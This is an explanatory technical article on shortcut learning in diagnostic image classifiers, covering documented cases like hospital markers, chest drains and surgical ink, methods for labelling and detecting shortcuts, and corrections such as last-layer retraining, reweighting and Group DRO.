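# Correcting shortcut learning in diagnostic image classifiers with few corrected examples

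## What is a shortcut in a diagnostic image classifier?

A diagnostic image classifier is a program that takes a medical image, such as a chest X-ray or a close-up of a mole, and returns a score for how likely a particular disease is. Most current classifiers are neural networks trained on thousands of images already labeled with a diagnosis. A shortcut is an image feature that predicts the diagnosis in those training images but is not evidence of the disease. If one hospital treats sicker patients than another and puts its own metal marker in the corner of every X-ray, the marker predicts illness, and a network can score well by detecting it. Other papers call a shortcut a spurious feature, a confounder or a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that appeared to do sums but was watching its questioner.

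A classifier that relies on a shortcut fails on patients for whom the usual link between the shortcut and the disease does not hold. Its developer has to remove the shortcut, often with only tens or hundreds of images in which someone has marked what is disease and what is not. The developer also has to show that the removal worked, often with a test set that is no bigger. Both tasks depend on how the shortcut arose.

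### How training lets a shortcut in

A network passes an image through many layers of arithmetic to produce a list of numbers, called the embedding. Its last layer combines those numbers into a single diagnosis score. Training sets the weights in all of these layers. For each image, the training program compares the score with the label and computes a loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct answer, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses. It then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over the whole collection of images many times.

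The label, "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", doesn't show where in the picture the pneumonia is. Any feature that correlates with the label can therefore lower the loss, whether it is a patch of inflamed lung or a metal token. The network also tends to learn easy features first. A bright token with the same shape in the same corner of hundreds of images gives a large and consistent drop in loss, while a faint shadow that looks different in every patient gives a smaller and noisier one. Once the network has learned to use the token, most images have a low loss and contribute little to further changes in the weights.

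### A worked example

A hypothetical dataset contains 1,000 chest X-rays, half from diseased patients and half from healthy ones. A marker appears on 95% of the diseased images and 5% of the healthy ones. A shortcut label records whether an image has the marker. Images with the same diagnosis and the same shortcut label form a group, so two diagnoses and one shortcut give four groups. A classifier could rely only on the marker and call every marked image diseased.

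| Diagnosis | Marker | Images | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased | Present | 475 | 475 |
| Diseased | Absent | 25 | 0 |
| Healthy | Present | 25 | 0 |
| Healthy | Absent | 475 | 475 |

The two groups of 25 are minority groups, in which the usual link between shortcut and diagnosis does not hold. Average accuracy is the share of all images that the classifier gets right. On a test set with the same make-up, it is 950 out of 1,000, or 95%. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy in the group where the classifier does worst. Here it is 0%, because the classifier misses every diseased patient without a marker and labels every healthy patient with one as diseased. On a balanced test set, with 250 images in each group, the same classifier's average accuracy is 50%, the same as random guessing.

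A second classifier ignores the marker and recognises the disease itself with 90% accuracy in every group, so its average accuracy is also 90%. A developer who chooses between the two classifiers by average accuracy on the first test set will choose the one that relies on the marker.

Relying on the marker also lowers the training loss. A network that gives a 95% chance of disease when it detects the marker and 5% when it does not reduces the average loss from 0.69 (the value for pure guessing) to 0.20, without having learned anything about the disease. Three quarters of the remaining loss comes from the 50 minority images, so training still pushes the network to classify them correctly. But a network with millions of weights can do that by memorising the 50 images, which does not help it diagnose new patients.

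Real classifiers rarely rely on only one feature. One that uses both the disease and the marker might get 98% right in the two large groups and 70% in the two small ones. Its average accuracy would be 96.6%, which wouldn't reveal the low accuracy in the small groups.

### The documented cases

Medical studies mostly report the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) rather than accuracy. The AUC is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen diseased image higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. A classifier that relies on a shortcut can still have a high AUC, as the marker reader above does on the first test set, with 0.95.

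An early large demonstration concerned pneumonia. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Labels drawn from the radiologists' reports put pneumonia at 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York but only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). A network that learned from both reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two places. On images from Indiana University's network, which had supplied no training data, it reached 0.815, with a confidence interval of 0.745 to 0.885. (A confidence interval is the range of true values compatible with a measured result, given the number of cases; the level is 95% here and below.)

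The same network's scores at individual hospitals help explain the drop at Indiana. It scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone. Within a single hospital, knowing the hospital cannot help distinguish the sick from the healthy, so much of the network's apparent skill had come from telling the hospitals apart. Ranking the pooled images only by hospital, without looking at any of them, gave 0.861.

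Zech and colleagues then deliberately varied the strength of the link. They drew training cohorts of 10,000 patients from each of the two hospitals and held overall pneumonia prevalence at about 5%. When prevalence was equal at both hospitals, the network scored 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 at Indiana. When prevalence was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 internally and 0.641 at Indiana. The stronger shortcut raised the internal score and lowered the external one. The Indiana figures are imprecise because that set held only 39 pneumonia cases, but chance is unlikely to explain this pattern.

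Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2018) studied 23,557 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai in *Deep Learning Predicts Hip Fracture using Confounding Patient and Healthcare Variables*. From the image alone, their networks identified the scanner model with an AUC of 1.00 and fractures with an AUC of 0.78. They then tested the fracture classifier on the same 207 fracture images several times, changing only the healthy images in the test set. Its AUC was 0.77 with randomly chosen healthy images and 0.76 with images matched for age and sex. Matching also for body mass index, pain and recent falls lowered it to 0.67. Matching for hospital variables too, such as the scanner and the department, lowered it to 0.52 (interval 0.46 to 0.58), which is indistinguishable from chance.

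This does not mean that every fracture classifier works this way. The one that failed was weak to begin with: it took its features from a network built for everyday photographs, shrank each X-ray to 299 by 299 pixels and squeezed the result into ten numbers, and a fine fracture line may well not survive that. Badgeley and colleagues ran the same matching test on a much stronger fracture classifier from Adelaide, which first located the hip joint and then examined it at high resolution. Its AUC was 0.99 before matching and 0.99 after. (The Adelaide records offered fewer variables to match on, so its test was also somewhat easier to pass.)

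In a third case the shortcut was a treatment. A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung, which doctors commonly treat by putting a drain through the chest wall. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined an existing classifier for the NIH X-rays. A radiologist reviewing its mistakes noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no drain. Labelling the drains in the test set confirmed the pattern, with an AUC of 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. The overall AUC was still 0.87 because 80% of the positive test cases had a drain. Patients with a drain are already being treated, so the classifier did worse on the patients who may still be in danger.

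Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, repeated the exercise with networks trained on CheXpert, a different public collection. Networks trained on 24,000 images had an AUC of 0.85 when all the positive test cases had drains and 0.77 when none did. On NIH images the same networks scored 0.81 and 0.66. Increasing the training set from 4,000 to 24,000 CheXpert images narrowed the gap on CheXpert only from about 0.10 to 0.08. Two data science students without medical experience supplied the CheXpert drain labels, which probably added some noise. A bigger limitation is that the test sets included no healthy patients with drains, one of the two minority groups, so the study could measure missed diagnoses but not the false alarms that drains might cause.

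Severity may also explain part of the gap, because doctors tend to drain larger collapses, which are easier to see anyway. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) reports that pneumothorax detection differed significantly between male and female patients in the natural data (p < 0.001), but not once the data were balanced for drains. That fits the shortcut explanation, but balancing for drains also partly balances severity, so the result cannot show which explanation is right.

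Skin lesions allow a cleaner experiment, because one can photograph the same lesion twice. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) did this with 130 lesions (107 benign moles and 23 melanomas), first bare and then with the violet ink that surgeons use to mark skin. They tested a classifier that had been trained on more than 120,000 images and had European approval as a medical device. Its specificity, the share of benign moles it correctly called benign, fell from 84.1% (interval 76.0% to 89.8%) on bare skin to 45.8% (36.7% to 55.2%) with ink, which raised false alarms from 17 to 58 out of 107. The AUC fell only from 0.969 to 0.922, because ink raised the scores of benign and malignant lesions alike and so mostly preserved their ranking.

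The ink almost certainly caused the false alarms. It is less clear why the classifier had learned to respond to ink. Winkler and colleagues suggest that surgeons' marks may have been common on the melanomas in its training images. When they cropped the marked images down to the lesion, specificity rose to 97.2%, well above the result on unmarked skin, so cropping must have changed something besides the ink.

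These cases date from the first years of deep learning in radiology and dermatology, and larger image collections have not solved the problem. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) deliberately built a shortcut with the same proportions as the worked example. They selected CheXpert images so that 95% of the training set showed either a man with fluid around the lung or a woman without it. The ordinary network scored an AUC of 0.79 on both CheXpert's standard test set and a test set with no link between sex and disease. It scored 0.46, slightly worse than guessing, on a test set with the link reversed, where 95% of the images showed either a woman with fluid or a man without it.

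A balanced test set alone would not have revealed the problem. Unlike the marker reader, this network had learned something about the fluid as well as about sex, which was enough for a respectable score on balanced data. Müller and Berens also applied a simple nearest-neighbour rule to the part of the embedding that the network used for the disease. The rule got the patient's sex right 85% of the time and the disease 68%. Because they created the link between sex and disease themselves, the experiment doesn't show how often one this strong arises in practice, but it does show how much a network can depend on one without the usual tests detecting it.

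### Local and diffuse shortcuts

The marker, the drain and the violet ink are local shortcuts. Each sits in one place, so a person can point to it and could, in principle, cover it up or cut it out. A ruler beside a mole and a coloured patch stuck to the skin are also local shortcuts. *“Shortcuts” Causing Bias in Radiology Artificial Intelligence* (Banerjee, Bhattacharjee et al., 2023) gives the example of the marker on portable X-rays from intensive care, where the patients are very ill.

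A diffuse shortcut is spread over the whole image. Contrast and sharpness are the standard examples in X-rays, and the tint of a laboratory's stain is one in tissue slides. Zech and colleagues also found a diffuse shortcut. Their network recognised the hospital in more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images, and the metal marker was a strong but unnecessary cue. When they divided NIH images into 49 regions, on average about 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, so covering the marker would have left most of the information that identified the hospital in place.

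Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, tested for contrast and sharpness separately. They split 46,894 normal chest X-rays at random into two halves, altered the contrast of one half, and trained a detector to tell the halves apart. They trained a second detector the same way for sharpness. Because neither half shows disease, each detector can only learn the alteration. They then ran the detectors on collections of COVID-19 X-rays. If contrast is unrelated to the diagnosis in a collection, the contrast detector should score about 0.5 at separating infected from uninfected patients.

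On three collections assembled by medical professionals, the detectors scored between 0.45 and 0.56. On COVIDx, a public collection popular with computer scientists, they scored 0.84 for sharpness and 0.81 for contrast. A diagnostic network trained on COVIDx had an AUC of 1.00 on COVIDx's own test images but only 0.57 to 0.61 on the other three collections. A network trained on a carefully assembled hospital collection had an AUC of 0.78 on that collection and 0.75 to 0.79 on others. Contrast and sharpness may not explain the whole drop for the COVIDx network, since other differences between the sources of COVIDx could have contributed. Earlier work had found COVID-19 classifiers relying on lead markers, for example. But removing markers is evidently not enough, since Zhang and colleagues point to a collection reduced to lung tissue alone in which shortcuts remained.

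Another reason diffuse shortcuts are harder to correct is that disease also shows up as edges and differences in contrast, so the shortcut and the evidence of disease appear in the same pixels and share some features.

### Why a test set from the same source cannot reveal them

Developers usually make a test set by setting aside a random part of the collection before training. This guards against memorisation, since the network has never seen the test images, but not against shortcuts. A random split preserves the link between the disease and the shortcut feature, whether that feature is a marker or a slight difference in sharpness. If 95% of the diseased training images carry a marker, so do about 95% of the diseased test images. Zech and colleagues stress the distinction between memorisation and shortcuts. All their results, internal and external, came from images the network had not seen,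 so overfitting in the usual sense cannot explain the gap between them.

Anyone who suspects that a classifier relies on drains can label them, form the groups and compute worst-group accuracy, as Oakden-Rayner and colleagues in effect did. But they have to suspect it first, because the average does not reveal the problem. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes similar hidden failures, on particular diagnoses, in newer models that combine images with text. A diffuse shortcut is harder to test for because there may be no label to form groups with. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that the usual check, splitting the test images by recorded attributes such as age or sex, cannot find failures caused by signal properties that are not in clinical records.

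Even a single hospital's images can come from several sources. Zech and colleagues found that a network could distinguish Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency X-rays with no errors on 6,254 images. Pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1% versus 32.8%), so a classifier could use the difference between the two sets of images as a shortcut. The researchers learned the reason for this difference only after inspecting the images by hand. The two departments had scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency images were stored with black and white reversed.

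## What is a corrected example, and how are shortcut labels obtained?

A corrected example is an image to which someone has added information that separates the disease from the shortcut. The table lists five kinds of corrected example, with the metal marker from the worked example as the shortcut. The last column covers the worst case, in which every diseased image has the marker and no healthy image does.

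| Corrected example | What a person has to do | When both minority groups are empty |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut label | Note whether the marker is present | Possible, but the label only repeats the diagnosis |
| Balanced set | Find equally many images from all four groups | Impossible |
| Mask | Outline the marker or another irrelevant region | Possible |
| Edited copy | Erase the marker, or paste it onto a clean image | Possible, and it fills the empty groups |
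| Judgement on a counterfactual image | Decide whether an altered image still shows the original diagnosis | Possible |

A counterfactual image is a copy that a program has changed as little as possible so that the classifier's answer changes. If the program turns "diseased" into "healthy" merely by removing the marker, the expert answers that the patient is still ill, and the copy becomes a diseased image without a marker. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared five correction methods, and only the one built on such judgements can work when both minority groups are empty. (They did not test masks or hand-edited copies.)

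Some of the other methods use a concept direction, the direction in embedding space along which images with the shortcut differ from images without it. These methods can tolerate one empty group. Suppose no healthy patient has the marker but 25 diseased patients lack it. Comparing marked with unmarked images among the diseased patients still isolates the marker, because every patient in the comparison has the disease. Without those 25, comparing marked with unmarked images would be the same as comparing diseased with healthy patients, and labelling more of the existing images would not help.

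### What the labels cost

Shortcut labels require the least from annotators, who often need not be doctors. In *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations* (Cheplygina, Damgaard and colleagues, 2023), two authors with no medical background studied medical tutorials and then looked for chest drains in 3,709 NIH X-rays. They kept the 3,543 images on which both were certain. A network trained on their labels detected drains with an AUC of 0.92 on images they had labelled, and 0.93 and 0.90 on two sets that a radiologist had labelled.

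The pair also labelled four kinds of tube in 1,011 images from PadChest, another public collection. They compared their labels with PadChest's own using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.91 for tracheostomy tubes and 0.72 for chest drains, but agreement was only moderate for feeding and breathing tubes. Most of the PadChest labels came from a program that reads radiology reports, so the program's errors may explain some of the disagreement. Diseases are harder to label. For pneumonia, Cheplygina and colleagues found almost no agreement between the labels supplied with the NIH images and those from later expert reviews. They still advise against using non-expert labels to claim that one algorithm beats another.

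A mask takes more work because someone has to trace an outline, and it suits only local shortcuts. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) also point out in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* that an artefact can lie on top of the evidence of disease, so masking the artefact removes both. When editing an image, whoever erases a marker has to fill in what was underneath, and a clumsy repair adds a new feature that a network can learn. Unlike a mask, editing can also deal with a diffuse shortcut, for instance by changing the contrast of an entire copy of the image.

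A balanced set needs only a few images, but someone has to find them, and minority groups are rare by definition.

### Spreading 40 labels over a whole collection

Labelling thousands of images by hand may be unnecessary if an existing network already represents the shortcut clearly. *SpurCon* (Nadir, Levi and colleagues, August 2026) starts from 40 labelled images, ten from each of the four groups. It passes them through BiomedCLIP, a network already trained on biomedical images paired with text, which turns each image into an embedding of 512 numbers. It then averages the 20 embeddings of images with the shortcut and, separately, the 20 without it. Every other training image gets the shortcut label of the average its embedding is closer to, measured by the cosine of the angle between them.

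The balance within the 40 matters because each average contains ten diseased and ten healthy patients. Disease therefore contributes roughly equally to both averages, and the difference between them mostly reflects the shortcut. If the 20 marked images were drawn at random from those in the worked example, 19 would be diseased on average, so the "marker" average would also reflect the disease.

The second stage uses these inferred labels to train a small network, called a projection head, that reshapes the embeddings. BiomedCLIP itself stays fixed. Training pulls together images with the same diagnosis and pushes apart images with different ones. For an image i and another image p in the same training batch, the program computes

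ℓ(i, p) = log [ exp(sim(i, p)/τ) / Σₐ exp(sim(i, a)/τ) ]

Here sim is the cosine similarity, the sum runs over all the other images a in the batch, and τ is a constant that sets how sharply the score reacts to differences. The value is close to zero when p is much more similar to i than anything else in the batch is, and strongly negative when other images are closer. The loss for image i is

−Σₖ (αₖ / |Pₖ|) Σ ℓ(i, p), with the inner sum over the images p in Pₖ

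where the sets Pₖ divide up the images that share i's diagnosis. Images from the same patient with a different shortcut label get the largest weight, α = 4. Two X-rays of one patient's collapsed lung, before and after doctors insert a drain, would be such a pair. Images from the same patient with the same shortcut label get 2, and images from other patients get 1. Finally, Nadir and colleagues fit a new last layer to the reshaped embeddings, giving images from small groups more weight.

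The method was tested on pneumothorax in CheXpert, where the shortcut is any medical device visible in the X-ray, and on melanoma in ISIC 2020, a public collection of skin images, where the shortcut is a ruler. The table gives accuracies in per cent. "Plain last layer" means a last layer fitted to the unaltered embeddings, and "reweighted last layer" adds only the group weights, which are computed from the inferred labels.

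| Method | Image network | CheXpert, worst group | CheXpert, average | ISIC 2020, worst group | ISIC 2020, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain last layer | BiomedCLIP | 35.6 | 63.9 | 0.0 | 98.2 |
| Reweighted last layer | BiomedCLIP | 71.0 | 80.0 | 58.6 | 74.8 |
| SpurCon | BiomedCLIP | 73.0 | 80.7 | 65.0 | 80.3 |
| Just Train Twice | ResNet-50 | 57.3 | 71.1 | 51.0 | 91.4 |
| Deep Feature Reweighting | ResNet-50 | 58.6 | 69.3 | 26.9 | 61.2 |
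| Contrastive Adapters | CLIP | 50.8 | 67.2 | 24.6 | 68.3 |

On CheXpert, worst-group accuracy rises by 37.4 points. Reweighting by the inferred labels accounts for 35.4 of those, and the projection head adds the other 2. The projection head helped much more on a set of artificial images that Nadir and colleagues created, where the 4-2-1 weights gave a worst-group accuracy of 80.7%, compared with 60.3% for equal weights. It helped less on CheXpert possibly because they filled the batches to balance the groups rather than to bring the same patient's images together, so the most heavily weighted pairs may have been scarce.

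The three rival methods cannot be ranked against SpurCon on these figures because they used networks first trained on everyday photographs, while SpurCon used one trained on medical images. Even reweighting the last layer, one of the simplest corrections, beats all three in the worst group on both collections. A fair comparison would give every method the same embeddings and shortcut labels.

The ISIC 2020 result is harder to interpret. Benign moles make up 98.2% of its test images, and the plain last layer's average accuracy is the same as that of a classifier that calls every image benign. Its worst-group accuracy of zero may have more to do with the rarity of melanoma than with rulers. Group weights correct for both, and the comparison includes no classifier reweighted by diagnosis alone, which would have separated the two effects. The AUC, which depends only on how the images are ranked,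 changed little. It was 0.863 for the plain last layer, 0.835 after reweighting and 0.848 for SpurCon.

### How good are the inferred labels?

Nadir and colleagues report an AUC of 0.973 for the inferred device labels on CheXpert and 0.809 for the ruler labels on ISIC 2020. The high CheXpert figure could reflect the tight link between devices and pneumothorax in these training images. Given the published group sizes, labeling every pneumothorax image "device" and every normal image "no device" would score 0.974.

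The group sizes are more informative. The training and validation images include 690 pneumothorax cases without a device, but the method assigned only 307 images to that group, so it gave at least 383 of the 690, more than half, the wrong shortcut label. It also assigned 344 normal images to the group with devices, which should contain only 221. These errors are mainly in the minority groups, the ones that matter for the correction.

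The labels were still good enough to double worst-group accuracy. Reweighting can tolerate missed minority images, because an image left in a large group keeps a small weight and does little harm, while the minority images the method found get large weights. The opposite error does more harm, because a majority image placed in a small group wrongly gets a large weight.

Nadir and colleagues tested how label errors affect accuracy on ISIC 2020 by deliberately corrupting labels. With four of the expert's 40 labels wrong, worst-group accuracy fell from 65.0% to 64.0%. With a fifth wrong, it fell to 58.9%, about the same as simple reweighting with uncorrupted labels. Corrupting a fifth of the inferred labels instead lowered it to 54.7%. Repeated runs differed by around four points, so only the larger drops are informative.

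The figure of 40 labels also excludes the work of finding the images. Only 221 of the 17,492 normal X-rays show a device, so an expert would need to view about 790 randomly chosen normal images to find ten with one. CheXpert has a column that records devices, but a hospital's own collection may not.

Pahde and colleagues shorten this search by ranking images for an annotator to check. They start with a small set of images known to contain the shortcut and fit a linear classifier that separates their embeddings from those of other images. The classifier's weights, h, are the concept direction. Each remaining image, with embedding a, gets the score s = h · a, the sum of the products of the matching entries in h and a. The annotator checks the highest-scoring images and corrects their labels, then the program refits the direction and ranks the images again. The rare images with the shortcut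 therefore tend to come first, and the annotator can catch some of the errors that a fully automatic method would leave in.

The ranking also revealed mistakes in existing labels. Among skin images listed as free of rulers, and X-rays listed as free of pacemakers, the highest-scoring examples did contain the object. However, the ranking works only if the numbers come from a suitable layer of the network. Pahde and colleagues could retrieve X-rays with pacemakers using layers near the output but not early ones, and the best layer differed between shortcuts.

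### When nobody knows what the shortcut is

All of these procedures start with someone who knows what to look for. When nobody does, a developer can examine how the classifier reaches its answers and look for odd patterns. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) does this for a whole collection of images at once. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) introduced it using photographs of everyday objects.

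The procedure first makes a heatmap for each image, showing how much each pixel contributed to the classifier's score. It uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the score among the units of the previous layer in proportion to what each contributed, then repeats this layer by layer back to the pixels. A unit that received 3 from one input and 1 from another passes three quarters of its share to the first and one quarter to the second. The pixel values therefore add up to the original score.

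SpRAy then shrinks the heatmaps to a common size and links each one to those most like it. A clustering algorithm divides the heatmaps into groups with few links between them, and a large gap in the eigenvalues of the matrix that describes the links indicates how many distinct clusters there are. An expert looks at each cluster and decides what the classifier was using. If the expert decides that the classifier recognised the images in one cluster by their marker, all of those images receive that shortcut label at once.

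Lapuschkin and colleagues found four clusters for pictures of horses. In one, the classifier relied on the horse and rider, in another on hurdles and similar surroundings, and in the other two on a photographer's source tag in the corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures had the tag, and pasting it onto a picture of a car changed the classifier's answer to "horse". With SpRAy, they also found that a neural network recognised aeroplanes partly by the plain blue padding at the edges of pictures, which they had missed when inspecting heatmaps by eye.

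Clustering pixel heatmaps works best when the shortcut always appears in the same place. Pahde and colleagues tried it on a melanoma classifier trained on images with several artefacts. Images with the dark circular rim of a microscope view, which the researchers had added artificially, formed a clear cluster. Images with rulers, which can lie anywhere in the picture, were scattered among the others, but they formed a cluster when the researchers used the contributions of units deeper in the network instead of pixels. An expert still has to judge the clusters, since an unusual one may be a valid but rare way of recognising the disease. Delzer and Bender found that the method works poorly when minority groups are tiny.

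The same heatmaps can reduce the work of drawing masks. If the program traces back the shortcut score s instead of the disease score, the bright pixels show where the shortcut is, and a brightness threshold turns them into a mask. Pahde and colleagues found that their masks for the microscope rim overlapped poorly with the true area, because the network responded mainly to the edge of the dark region.

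### Searching the embeddings

Another approach is to cluster the embeddings and look for clusters on which the classifier does unusually well or badly. *Slicing Through Bias* clusters diseased and healthy patients separately and ranks the clusters by Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the truth. For pneumothorax, this method found the known shortcut, chest drains. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, it suggested a previously unreported shortcut, heart monitor cables.

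The researchers checked this by labelling only 400 images, 100 each from the best and worst clusters of diseased and healthy patients. Among patients without atelectasis, cables appeared in 95% of the images from the worst cluster and 10% from the best. Among patients with atelectasis, they appeared in 50% from the worst and 99% from the best. A classifier that took cables as a sign of disease would produce this pattern, but the researchers did not remove the cables to see whether the score changed. The check also depended on someone noticing the cables. *Domino* (2022) makes that easier by describing each cluster in words, including clusters of medical images, but a slight difference in sharpness may be hard to describe.

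*ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang) does not require anyone to name the shortcut. It takes images that have different true diagnoses but receive the same prediction from the classifier, such as diseased patients correctly called diseased and healthy patients wrongly called diseased. It then searches for a small set of directions in embedding space that is enough on its own to produce that prediction for both groups. Features that both groups share cannot distinguish the diagnoses, so the method retrains the last layer not to rely on them. It needs no shortcut labels, but it needs misclassified images, and a small held-out set with almost no minority patients may not contain them. In medicine, the shared feature may also be a real sign of disease that occurs in some healthy people, and a radiologist would have little to check because the direction has no name.

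Other tools test whether an embedding contains a particular attribute. In *ShortKit-ML*, Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) combined more than 20 detectors in one package and evaluated 13 that need only the embeddings and labels. They ran 12 of these on artificial embeddings with a shortcut of known strength. Three flagged a shortcut every time, even when there was none. Requiring seven of the 12 to agree eliminated the false positives, but only five detectors flagged the shortcut at the weakest setting, an effect size of 0.2, so the rule would miss a shortcut that weak. Four never flagged one, because they rely on training behaviour or predictions that artificial embeddings do not have.

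On CheXpert, Cajas and colleagues used 13 detectors to look for the patient's sex, age and race in the embeddings of seven networks. Six to eight of the detectors flagged sex. Three of the 13 always raise an alarm, and leaving them out reduces the count to three to five of ten. Linear classifiers could predict sex from most of the embeddings but could not predict race, although some other detectors flagged it. An audit based only on linear classifiers could miss a shortcut that the network encodes nonlinearly. The evidence on race is weaker than the counts suggest, because within each network exactly the same detectors flagged race as flagged age. Cajas and colleagues attribute this partly to the detectors' yes-or-no thresholds.

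The package needs a label for every attribute it tests, so someone must label chest drains before it can check a suspicion about them. Cajas and colleagues also caution that finding an attribute in an embedding does not prove that the classifier relies on it, since the last layer may give it no weight.

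## Can retraining on a small balanced set remove a shortcut?

Retraining on a small balanced set can weaken a shortcut with little computation, provided the network has already learned to recognise the disease. The simplest version, Deep Feature Reweighting, retrains only the last layer and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) proposed it in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* after finding that networks that fail on minority groups have often learned the features needed to classify them correctly.

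Much of their evidence comes from Waterbirds, a standard dataset of bird photographs pasted onto pictures of land or water. The classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the background is the shortcut, since 95% of the training birds appear on the matching background. An ordinary network scored 73.8% in the worst group. When the researchers replaced every background with plain grey, the same network scored 93.7%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on birds against grey. Even a network trained without any mismatched birds, which scored 38.4% in the worst group, reached 94% on grey.

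So these networks could recognise birds almost as well as if there had been no shortcut, but they gave the background too much weight whenever a picture had one. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the score for a whole picture was roughly the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone. The last layer adds the two, so it is a sensible place to intervene.

### How the refit works

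The developer first trains a network in the ordinary way, with no shortcut labels. A separate held-out set then supplies the images for the correction, and these do need shortcut labels. The developer keeps every image from the smallest group in that set and draws the same number at random from each of the others. The frozen network turns each image into an embedding z, and the developer rescales every number in the embeddings to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Finally, logistic regression fits a new last layer by finding the weights w and the constant b that minimise

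(1/n) Σᵢ log[1 + exp(−yᵢ(w · zᵢ + b))] + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|

Here n is the number of images, yᵢ is +1 for a diseased patient and −1 for a healthy one, and w · zᵢ + b is the diagnosis score. The first term is the usual training loss. The second penalizes large weights, with strength λ.

Retraining uses the shortcut label only to select the images for this formula, not as a term in it, and this selection corrects the classifier. In the worked example's training set, 95% of the images with a marker show disease, so putting weight on the marker lowers the loss. In the balanced set, only half of the images with a marker show disease, so weight on the marker alone no longer helps.

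### What 25 images per group can support

The smallest group limits the size of the balanced set. If the held-out set has the same make-up as the worked example, each minority group contributes 25 images, so the balanced set has 100 and the other 900 go unused. The embedding has 1,024 numbers in DenseNet-121 and 2,048 in ResNet-50, two networks common in medical imaging. With far more weights than images, a linear layer can almost always fit all 100 diagnoses perfectly, even randomly assigned ones. Some of the numbers will also look informative by chance. Among 2,048 numbers unrelated to the disease, roughly 90 would have a correlation with the diagnosis stronger than 0.2 in a sample of 100.

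The penalty limits this by keeping a weight at exactly zero unless moving it would lower the average loss at a rate greater than λ, so numbers with only a weak link to the diagnosis drop out. If λ is too small, chance correlations stay in, and if it is too large, real signs of disease drop out too. Kirichenko and colleagues tried seven strengths. They fitted the layer on half of the held-out set, picked the strength with the best worst-group accuracy on the other half, and then refitted the layer on the whole set. With 25 images per group, the half used to pick the strength has only 12 or 13 from each, so a single image changes a group's accuracy by about eight percentage points. Delzer and Bender found that choosing settings becomes unreliable when minority images are this scarce.

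Kirichenko and colleagues also repeated the fit ten times with different random draws and averaged the weights. This uses more of the images in the large groups, but every draw contains the same 25 minority images, so averaging does not remove the effect of any peculiarities in them.

On Waterbirds, the refit raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which sex is a shortcut for hair colour, it raised worst-group accuracy from 46.9% to 88.3%. Average accuracy fell by about four points on both, as expected when a classifier stops using a feature that is usually right. Retraining every layer from scratch on the same balanced images gave much lower worst-group accuracy, 35.6% on Waterbirds and 77.8% on CelebA, because the set was large enough to reweigh existing features but too small to learn new ones.

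The result can also depend on whether the network was already trained on the balanced images. When Kirichenko and colleagues drew them from the original training set, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 80.7%. It was 89.0% when they kept the minority images out of the first stage of training and used them only for the refit. This is probably because a network partly memorises its training images, so their embeddings separate more cleanly than those of new images. On Waterbirds, accuracy was almost the same either way (90.2% and 89.9%).

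### Subsampling, reweighting and Group DRO

The same shortcut labels can also guide the training of the whole network. Subsampling discards images until every group is the same size as the smallest, which leaves 100 of the 1,000 images in the worked example. Reweighting keeps every image but divides its loss by the size of its group, so a minority image counts 19 times as much as a majority one.

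Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) changes the goal of training. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, and Group DRO looks for the network weights θ that solve

min over θ of [ max over g of L_g(θ) ]

where L_g is the average loss in group g. In practice the training program uses a softer version, in which the groups with the highest current loss get more weight. For a classifier that relies on the marker, those are the two groups of 25.

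On Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues list worst-group accuracies of 91.4% for Group DRO, 89.1% for subsampling and 92.9% for their own method, which refits the last layer. On CelebA, the figures are 88.9%, 85.6% and 88.3%, in the same order. The scores are close, but Group DRO and subsampling need a shortcut label for every training image, while the last-layer refit needs those labels only for the held-out set. All of these results relied on validation sets with plenty of minority images to choose the settings, and a hospital with 25 images per group doesn't have such a set.

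Neither reweighting nor Group DRO stops a large network from memorising the 50 minority images. Once the network has memorised them, their loss is close to zero, and multiplying it by 19 still leaves it close to zero. The worst group's loss is also close to zero, so Group DRO has almost no loss left to reduce. Delzer and Bender describe the same failure, in which a network overfits the few minority images and keeps its shortcut.

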